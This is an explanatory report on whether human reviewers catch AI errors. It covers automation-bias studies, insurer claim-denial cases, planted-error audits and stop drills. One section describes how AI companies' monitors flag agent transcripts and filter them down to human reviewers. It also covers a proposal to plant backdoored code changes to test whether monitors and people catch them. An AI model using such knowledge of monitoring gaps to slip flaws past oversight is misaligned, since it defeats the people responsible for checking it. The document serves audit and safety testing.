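The largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

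| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how readers respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs. The figures also don't show what the readers would have scored on the 12 cases without advice.

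Experience also protected readers against AI false alarms on brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 in both conditions. The study had only nine readers, so each group was very small, and one expert unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

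AI advice can improve people's accuracy on average even if they do worse when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the AI would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). For students, who gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, the threshold would be about 42%. A manager can therefore correctly report that accuracy improved after the firm introduced AI, even if reviewers miss most of its errors.

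### Overriding sound advice

Professionals also underuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own readings, as if the two were based on separate evidence.

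*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Doctors with access to a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model could have done much better, but they either prompted it poorly or didn't accept its answers.

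Later trials have shown better results for doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial from this year in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors and the AI together still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Are people and AI better together?

TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that people and machines work better in combination. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) had already tested that belief in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely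 individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team ran two tasks with the same screen design and equally accurate AI systems:

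| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust advice about it. The radiologists' results fit this idea, but it is still a hypothesis.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only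 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Even so, the results match those of the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different experiments.

The firm therefore needs evidence that its reviewer performs better than the agent. As models improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks. But an average score is a poor guide to rare and serious errors, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average quality of replies may still be worth having if they reliably stop the ones that disclose personal data.

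### Where review works

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the same readers diagnosed lung tissue more accurately with AI than without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of these, by the trial's strict definition, adopting the AI's error harmed the reader's diagnosis. The readers didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without AI. Still, the AI's mistakes misled them far less often than the invented suggestions misled the mammogram readers.

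Reviewers seem to do best when they have information the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists improved when given contextual information the AI didn't have, but not when given the AI's predictions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which people questioning a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and unaided people. They concluded that the participants' own knowledge probably helped. People could answer when they knew the answer and defer to the model when they didn't, without ever catching it in an error. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so the firm's reviewers will keep it only if they can see information the agent can't, such as a note of yesterday's phone call with the customer.

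Errors also have to be easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer can compare a refund amount with the customer's file in seconds, but may need ten minutes to work out whether the agent applied the right clause of the refund policy. The example of the Greek teachers shows that even a visible error can get through review.

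There is less evidence about time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7%. It didn't find that time pressure made the bias more common, though it may have had too few cases to detect a change. Time pressure did appear to make the errors worse. Careful use of AI can also take longer. *AI Consilium* cites a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients' care but spent more time on it. A firm that expects AI to save time and reviewers to catch its errors should check whether both are happening.

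There are plausible arguments that feedback helps reviewers catch mistakes, but little direct evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants complained that they couldn't judge their own decisions or the AI's because they never learned how either had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, but none of the experiments described here compared reviewers who received such data with reviewers who didn't. The mammography experiment does suggest that reviewers without feedback can come to trust a system too much, since the readers' only experience of the system before it began to fail was ten correct suggestions in a row. The firm's reviewers have a similar experience every morning with an agent that is usually right, which is one reason to measure their catch rate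 with planted errors.

### What explanations and training change

Software suppliers often present explanations as the remedy for automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In a 2026 analysis, they linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but cautioned that the experiments with explanations may differ in other ways too. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

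An explanation can raise agreement with the AI whether or not the AI is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured this with 46 physicians, who answered questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians rated a source as supporting the model's answer, those who had been wrong adopted the right advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But those who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. Because the physicians rated the sources themselves, the citations may not have caused the whole change. A reviewer who sees a link to the firm's refund policy under a draft should still open the link.

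Arguments against the AI's answer look more promising than arguments for it. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 online participants difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

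The strongest evidence that training helps people catch AI mistakes is for training in the task itself. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI advice about cancers nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation held steady. The rotation was not randomly assigned, and the advanced residents had more experience in general, which may explain part of the difference.

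Telling people that AI makes mistakes has much less support. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study knew that their adviser might discriminate, but followed it as readily as the fair one. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". The team is developing a course that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, but has no results yet. Until someone shows that such courses work, the firm would probably gain more from a day spent studying its refund rules and correcting real drafts than from a talk on automation bias.

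## How can an auditor measure whether an organisation's reviewers catch mistakes?

Published experiments on recruiters, teachers and doctors give an auditor good reason to doubt the firm's reviewers, but the auditor has to measure at the firm how well its four reviewers check the email agent's drafts. The software already keeps some useful records, and reading them before setting up a test takes little effort.

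### What the existing records show

The simplest check is for the auditor to compare the reviewers' workload with the hours they have. Suppose each of the four reviewers has half an hour a day for approving drafts. Over 62 working days that makes 124 hours, or just under two minutes for each of the quarter's 4,000 emails. The auditor then redoes the check on 20 emails, reading each draft against the customer's file, and needs three minutes on average. At that speed, reviewing all 4,000 would take 200 hours. The reviewers may be quicker than the auditor, but they are probably skipping part of the check, and more training won't give them the time to do it in full.

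The software also records when a reviewer opens a draft and when they release it. Suppose the typical gap is 70 seconds, but for 900 emails it is under five seconds. Nobody can read a draft and look up a customer's file in five seconds, so those 900 went out without a proper check. A long gap is much weaker evidence that a check took place, because the reviewer may have left the draft open while away from their desk. If the order system records which files reviewers open, that record is better evidence. If it shows that they opened the file for only 2,600 emails, they released the other 1,400 without checking the customer's file.

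Shorter review times can also mislead an auditor. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the screen people use to check an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with the new screen and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An auditor with only the timings and a staff survey would have reported a success. Users quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking less when they were rushed, when a task seemed unimportant or when they trusted the AI, and some did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. The paper concludes that the amount of interaction with an AI is not, by itself, evidence of effective oversight.

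The override rate is useful mainly when it is low. Suppose the software assigns drafts at random, and each reviewer gets about 1,000 a quarter. Three reviewers override 11%, 9% and 8% of their drafts, and the fourth overrides 2%. If 8% of drafts are wrong, the fourth reviewer received about 80 wrong drafts but made only 20 overrides, so this reviewer caught at most a quarter of the errors. The 8% is an estimate, but even at 5% this reviewer would have caught at most 40%. An auditor can't draw a similar conclusion from the other three rates, because those reviewers may have overridden correct drafts and missed wrong ones. If the software doesn't assign drafts at random, the auditor can't compare the four reviewers without knowing which kinds of drafts each one gets, such as refund disputes.

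A low override rate may also result from an instruction. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, owns naviHealth, whose software predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Targets at any employer could have the same effect, so the auditor should read reviewers' targets and bonus rules before drawing conclusions about their judgement.

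### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-known figure on review times concerns another American health insurer, Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test necessary. Doctors then signed off denials of the mismatched claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing off 50 took ten seconds. The reporters relied on internal documents and on former employees, some of them anonymous.

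An auditor would want to know how review time was measured. If a doctor signs 50 claims with one click, then 1.2 seconds per claim is an average over batches, and nobody looked at any single claim for that long. The number of claims is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on timing. ProPublica reported that one Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken 336 hours, about every working hour in those months. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

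Cigna disputes the account. Cigna (2023) describes the process, called PxDx, as simple software that matches codes without using AI or an algorithm. It adds that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by Cigna members, the company's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure "inaccurate" but offered no figure of their own. They argued that doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that others had developed from the medical literature.

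A doctor who reads each file may add little if a rule is right and the software applies it correctly, but Cigna's policies said that a medical director made these decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that this wording does not let an algorithm decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button". The judge was testing whether the complaint stated a valid claim and did not find that Cigna's doctors had only pushed a button. He dismissed the members' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, reports that the judge also accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never denied three of the plaintiffs' claims.

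The rest of the case continues. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August named two remaining plaintiffs and proposed a timetable, running to March 2027, for arguing over a class action. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

Review times can become a target too. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, said a dashboard logged how long doctors took over reviews and that speed helped determine raises and bonuses. Cigna said the scores did not track individual doctors. ProPublica's follow-up article, reposted by PNHP, says the dashboard allotted four minutes for a prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Day said colleagues told her they couldn't do the work well in that time. If an auditor found that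 every review lasted about four minutes, those times would reflect the target.

None of these figures shows how many denials were wrong. ProPublica describes one wrong denial, of a $350 vitamin D test. An outside doctor ruled that the test had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. The complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be applied to all denials. To find the real error rate, an auditor would have to re-decide a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

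### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose another insurer's AI proposes 10,000 decisions to the day shift and 10,000 to the night shift, and gets 300 wrong in each set.

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught and corrected | 210 | 90 |
| Correct decisions wrongly reversed | 194 | 314 |
| Total overrides | 404 | 404 |
| AI errors missed | 90 | 210 |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 284 | 524 |

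Both shifts override 4.04% of decisions, so the override rate alone does not distinguish them. The day shift catches 70% of the AI's errors and the night shift 30%. Without review, each shift would have 300 wrong decisions. The day shift's review reduces that to 284, while the night shift's raises it to 524.

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as from the AI, so an auditor has to count false overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations monitor the quality of overrides and explicitly test reviewing power instead of relying on nominal claims of human review.

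An auditor can check the quality of overrides with little work. If they draw 50 overrides from each shift and decide the cases independently, about 26 of the day shift's overrides will be correct, compared with 11 of the night shift's. Missed errors are much harder to count this way because they are scattered among 9,596 accepted decisions. A sample of 200 accepted decisions would contain about two errors from the day shift and four from the night shift, a difference that chance could easily produce.

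A high catch rate can mislead as well. Signal detection theory, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) traces to a 1966 book by Green and Swets, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they tell wrong from right) from their criterion (how much doubt they need before they act). If the day shift became readier to override without getting better at judging, and reversed 5% of correct decisions instead of 2%, its catch rate would rise from 70% to about 82% in the simplest version of the theory. But it would also reverse 485 correct decisions, leaving about 538 wrong decisions in total, more than the night shift.

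### How to plant errors

A planted error is a wrong output that the auditor inserts to see whether reviewers catch it. Because the auditor knows the right answer beforehand, they do not need to search thousands of accepted cases for the few that were wrong.

The auditor first lists the mistakes the agent makes, using complaints, past corrections and the firm's own test results, and sorts them by type and severity. Severe mistakes need to appear more often among the planted cases than they do in real mail, because a privacy breach matters even if it happens only twice a year.

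Next, the auditor makes the test cases. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a procedure for testing AI judgement in science, gives a good method, which is to establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference copy, and introduce one known change. For the firm, the auditor takes a correct reply to an invented customer and changes one fact, such as the refund amount. The order system must hold a matching file for that customer so that a reviewer who opens it will find the right figure.

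Someone else should then check that each planted error is an error. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws planted in experiment designs, shows human experts the original and altered versions side by side and asks which is sounder. It then reveals the planted flaw, and the experts rate it valid, ambiguous or invalid. The auditor can do the same with two experienced employees who don't review the agent's drafts, and discard anything they call ambiguous. Otherwise the test may count a reviewer as missing an error when the change was only a matter of taste.

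The planted drafts go into the ordinary queue, unannounced, at random times across the quarter and across all four reviewers. The queue must look the same as on any other day, and the supervisor shouldn't know which drafts are tests.

The planted drafts must never reach a recipient. The IT department sets the mail gateway to hold every email on the auditor's list, whatever the reviewer clicks, and tries this out with harmless drafts before the first real test. Two people keep the list. Afterwards, the auditor removes the invented customers from the order system and leaves the planted cases out of the firm's statistics.

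Suppose the auditor plants 40 errors and gets these results:

| Planted error | Severity | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's address or order | High | 10 | 9 |
| Threat of legal action left unanswered | High | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong refund amount | Medium | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong clause of the returns policy | Medium | 10 | 4 |
| All | | 40 | 28 |

The catch rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%. To show how far luck could have moved it, the auditor can use a formula published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927. For a rate p on n cases, the range is

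(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 40, the centre is 0.748 ÷ 1.096, or 68%, and the margin is 0.150 ÷ 1.096, or 14 percentage points either way. The range therefore runs from about 55% to 82%. For a single reviewer who caught seven of ten, it would run from 40% to 89%, which is too wide to justify a conversation about that person's performance. The rows of the table are just as uncertain, so the four catches out of ten on the returns policy tell the auditor where to look next and don't establish a rate.

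The auditor also plants correct drafts, with answers verified in the same way, to measure false overrides. Rewording a correct draft doesn't count as a false override if it stays correct. Suppose reviewers spoil six of 120 correct drafts, or 5%. About 3,680 of the quarter's 4,000 drafts are correct and 320 are wrong, so at these rates reviewers would correct 224 wrong drafts and spoil 184 correct ones. The range around 5% runs from 2.3% to 10.5%, or from 85 spoiled drafts to 386, so the auditor can't yet tell whether review reduces the total number of errors. Finding out would take far more correct test cases than wrong ones.

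The 70% catch rate also depends on the mix of errors the auditor chose. Suppose that in real emails 60% of errors concern the returns policy, 25% refund amounts, 10% legal threats and 5% other customers' data. The same results would imply a catch rate of about 56%. The reviewers would correct 178 emails and introduce errors into 184, leaving the firm with six more wrong emails than if nobody had checked. The review might still be worth its cost if it stops nine out of ten privacy breaches, but the board can judge that only if the auditor reports the catch rate for each type of error.

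### What airports have learned

Airports have planted errors in routine work for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a security screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was a projection. Airports usually do this to 1% to 4% of bags. Under EU rules, screeners who detect less than a minimum share of projected threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen.

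In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1,199,838 such events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years to find out how many events it takes before a screener's score reflects ability more than luck. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. To estimate it, they repeatedly split each screener's events into two halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other.

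Reliability rose with the number of events as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, 200 events give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. About 100 events per screener were enough to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, when screeners missed more than one projection in ten. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which required 214 events on average.

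The number of events needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the eighth. Screeners had come to detect nearly all the projections, so their scores were too close together to distinguish better screeners from worse ones. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

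The researchers also checked the scores against covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport try to carry real prohibited items through security. Across 1,184 tests, the odds of a screener finding the item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their projection score. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure real detection ability, though it comes from one airport. The study has no data on false alarms, because the system couldn't separate them from bags that screeners rightly stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

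The firm is much smaller than an airport. If planted errors make up 2.9% of the queue, as the projections did at that airport, each of the four reviewers will see 29 a quarter. Collecting 100 results for each reviewer would take nearly a year, and collecting 214 would take almost two. So the auditor can report on the team each quarter, but shouldn't let managers use the results to rank or penalise individuals.

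The test results also need auditing. GAO (2016), the US Congress's audit office, found that individual airports had not been sending complete projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This left the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, short of data for improving its training. The TSA has since acted on GAO's recommendation to fix this. At the firm, the auditor should check that every planted draft has a recorded result, since a reviewer's missing results may be the bad ones.

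### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones. The airport's screeners detected 79% of items in covert tests and a larger share of the projections. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on projections should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. The auditor should therefore treat the catch rate on planted errors as optimistic. To limit the problem, the auditor can build some planted cases from errors that reviewers let through and customers later reported. These will be harder than average, since somebody has already missed each one. If reviewers catch 75% of the ordinary planted errors and 45% of those built from past misses, the true rate probably lies somewhere between.

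**Added errors change how closely people look.** People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which Buser and colleagues call the target prevalence effect. According to its title, a 2013 study by Jeremy Wolfe and others, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), found that trained airport screeners miss rare targets too. Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly to counter this effect. The effect also means a test which adds errors may improve the performance it is supposed to measure.

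Planting errors changes how often reviewers meet them, and the change is larger when the AI is more accurate. With 320 wrong drafts already in the queue, 40 planted ones raise the share from 8% to just under 9%, which reviewers would hardly notice. If a better model cuts the real errors to 20, the same 40 triple the number. The measured catch rate would then describe reviewers who meet errors three times as often as they would without the test. The best solution is to keep the test running all year, as airports do, so that reviewers always work under the same conditions. A firm that tests for one month and then stops shouldn't assume that the result still holds.

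Reviewers may also miss a larger share of mistakes when a better model makes mistakes rarer. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), people miss rare threats because they become more reluctant to report one. Auditors should therefore repeat the test after each upgrade, even when the upgrade clearly improved the drafts.

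Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible artefacts, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through a solid object, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun too large for the purse it lay on. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose because about two-thirds of the images had neither fault. They worry, however, that screeners will learn to search for artefacts instead of weapons.

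Reviewers might recognise a planted error by a telltale sign, such as an invented customer with no order history or a draft that always arrives on the hour. The auditor can check after the quarter ends by showing reviewers 20 planted errors and 20 real ones and asking them to tell the two apart. If they get 27 or more right, which would happen only about 2% of the time by guessing, the planted errors are recognisable and the auditor should discount the measured catch rate. TSA's *Covert Testing* describes how American testers start again with harder tests once officers consistently detect the old ones.

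Immediate feedback can also mislead reviewers. A screener who presses the button and learns that no test image was projected may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. The firm can avoid this by giving reviewers their results weekly, when no live draft depends on the answer.

Staff may reasonably feel deceived if the tests come as a surprise. The firm can avoid this by announcing the programme without revealing which cases are tests. Similarly, American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know. The announcement should explain that the tests measure the whole review process, including its time limits and screens, and that results from small samples won't count against anyone. In some countries the firm must consult staff representatives first. If managers punish missed errors anyway, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting more drafts, which will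 increase the number of false overrides.

Planted drafts also leave part of the process untested, because they enter the queue after the agent has done its work. Buser and colleagues say that projections can't replace covert tests for a similar reason. At the firm, the auditor can run a covert test by writing in as a customer with an awkward request, such as a refund on an order that someone else placed, and checking the reply.

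### Testing the reviewers at AI companies

Companies that build AI need the same test. Apollo Research has tested the AI monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use to watch their own agents, but its paper *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that no comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors has been run or made public. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and measuring the share that both the monitors and the people miss.

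The test should cover the automated filtering as well as the reviewers, because reviewers may see only a small share of the flaws. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 after further automated filtering. Suppose an internal auditor at such a company plants 200 flaws. The monitors flag 160, the filter passes 16 of those to a person, and the person recognises 12. The reviewer caught 75% of the flaws that reached them, but the company caught only 6% of those planted. The auditor should therefore record the stage at which each flaw was missed. In this example, training the reviewer could catch at most four more flaws, while changing the filter might catch many more.

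Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model, and counting how many the decision-makers reject. The idea is sound, but companies make few such decisions. If executives rejected all five planted proposals in a year, the auditor could rule out only a miss rate of 45% or more. Executives would probably also guess that they were being tested. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and that such tests plausibly overstate how much people detect in practice.

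### Should the law require such tests?

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Johannes Walter, an economist at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, objected that the draft relied on people to catch harmful outputs without addressing whether they could. In *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), he cited evidence that people can trust an algorithm too much or overrule it when they shouldn't. British police using facial recognition believed it was about three times as accurate as it was, and American judges overruled risk scores in ways that jailed more people without making the public safer. He opposed abandoning oversight altogether, because in another study people did overrule many of an algorithm's mistakes.

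Walter proposed that every high-risk system should have to pass a test of its human oversight as part of the conformity assessment required before sale. The test would establish whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. At its simplest, it would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the AI would have produced alone. Under the proposal, the law would limit or prohibit reliance on oversight that failed to prevent harm or made it worse. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter went further and called for randomised controlled trials.

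Walter also wanted the tests to examine feedback. In an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions did both. This is some of the more direct evidence that feedback helps, though Walter expects it to work mainly where the algorithm, the task and the people stay the same. An AI agent doesn't meet the first of these conditions if its vendor keeps changing the model.

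The Act as adopted sets no minimum catch rate, so Walter is still right that a law that relies on reviewers to prevent harm should require evidence that they do. His remedy is hard to apply, because a trial that the provider runs before sale can't reflect the pace that each employer later sets, and its result goes out of date with the next model. A workable rule would have to put part of the duty on the organisations that use the system.

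An internal auditor can run the simplest version of Walter's test without any new law. The agent's log holds the original drafts, and the email archive holds the versions reviewers sent. The auditor picks 400 emails at random and has someone grade both versions without knowing which is which. If 32 drafts and 29 sent emails were wrong, the reviewers made little difference to the number of wrong emails. A sample that size may contain no privacy breaches, so the auditor still needs planted errors to find out whether reviewers would stop one.

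## Can the people in charge stop or overrule the system when it matters?

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice a bad draft, but a reviewer who notices one may still be unable to do anything about it. The supervisor may overrule every refusal, or the agent may send a hundred similar emails before anyone answers the phone. The auditor should therefore test separately what happens after someone spots a problem.

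Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. Overseers need enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over themselves (they aren't exhausted, for example), the intention to do the job properly, and the power to intervene. Catch rates mostly reflect the first three conditions. The power to intervene has parts that an auditor can test one by one:

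- a mechanism, such as a switch or a rejected draft, that does what its label promises;
- the authority to use it without asking someone who may refuse or be on holiday;
- enough time to use it before the effect becomes irreversible;
- a fallback, so that the work continues while the system is off.

TechDispatch says it is a mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide or a suitable way to override the system. It also uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A reviewer who signs off the agent's emails but cannot switch it off is in that position.

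### How to run a stop drill

The AI Act's oversight article will require that people can stop high-risk systems, but a firm that has never used its stop button doesn't know whether it works. An auditor can test this with a stop drill, in which someone orders the system off and the auditor times the response.

1. Choose the live system or a mirrored copy. The live system gives better evidence, and a quiet hour limits the disruption. If a stop could hurt customers, use a copy with the same connections and queues. Either way, the manager responsible for the system agrees to the drill and names someone who can call it off.
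2. Write down beforehand who may order a stop, how long it should take and what should happen to unfinished work.
3. Have a reviewer on duty give the order through the normal channel. The engineer who built the system would know shortcuts that the reviewer doesn't. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when.
4. Time each step from records such as call logs and the history of settings changes, since people's memories of a hurried half-hour are unreliable.
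5. Check the actions in progress. The auditor puts test cases at different stages beforehand. If the agent pays a refund but stops before marking the order as refunded, it may pay again when it restarts.
6. Check that the system stays stopped. Monitoring software may restart it automatically, a scheduled job may wake it overnight, or a second copy may still be running. The auditor watches the mail gateway and the provider's count of requests for at least a day.
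7. Check that staff kept the work going, then watch the restart and see who authorised it.

Suppose the firm now lets the agent pay refunds without approval, and during a sale it pays six a minute. If a fault added €40 to each refund, the firm would lose €240 a minute. The drill gives these times:

| Time | Event | Minutes taken | Loss at €240 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reviewer reports the fault to the supervisor | | |
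| 10:09 | Supervisor reads the message | 9 | €2,160 |
| 10:21 | Supervisor reaches the operations manager, who alone may stop the agent | 12 | €2,880 |
| 10:26 | Manager gives the order | 5 | €1,200 |
| 10:28 | Administrator switches the agent off | 2 | €480 |
| 10:35 | Last refund already in the queue is paid | 7 | €1,680 |
| | Total | 35 | €8,400 |

Getting permission took 26 of the 35 minutes. A faster switch would save at most €480, while letting any reviewer pause the agent would save most of the €6,240 lost before the manager gave the order. A mistaken pause would delay some refunds by a few minutes, so the firm can give many people this power. It would need to be more careful about who can stop a system if a sudden stop could injure someone.

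A separate fault was that turning off the agent did not stop the payments it had already requested. A switch that also froze the payment queue would have saved another €1,680. If the board will accept a loss of at most €2,000, the whole chain has to take less than eight minutes and 20 seconds.

The drill starts when someone reports the fault, so it doesn't count the time before anyone notices. If reviewers check refunds once an hour, a fault would run for 30 minutes on average before anyone saw it, and the firm would lose another €7,200. Stopping the system faster after the report wouldn't reduce this loss, but checking refunds more often could.

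Some harms happen too quickly for people to stop them. An email that reveals a customer's medical details, for example, does its damage on delivery. The firm could hold outgoing mail for ten minutes to give people time to stop a bad email, but that would not have been long enough in this drill, where they took 35 minutes.

### Can the firm work without the agent?

People hesitate to stop a system if they have no other way to do its work. The firm receives about 65 emails a day that need a reply. If an employee needs eight minutes to write each one unaided, a day's replies take almost nine hours. The four reviewers have two hours a day between them, enough for 15 replies, so the backlog would grow by 50 emails a day. By the end of the first week it would reach 250, and managers would be under pressure to turn the agent back on even if nobody had fixed it.

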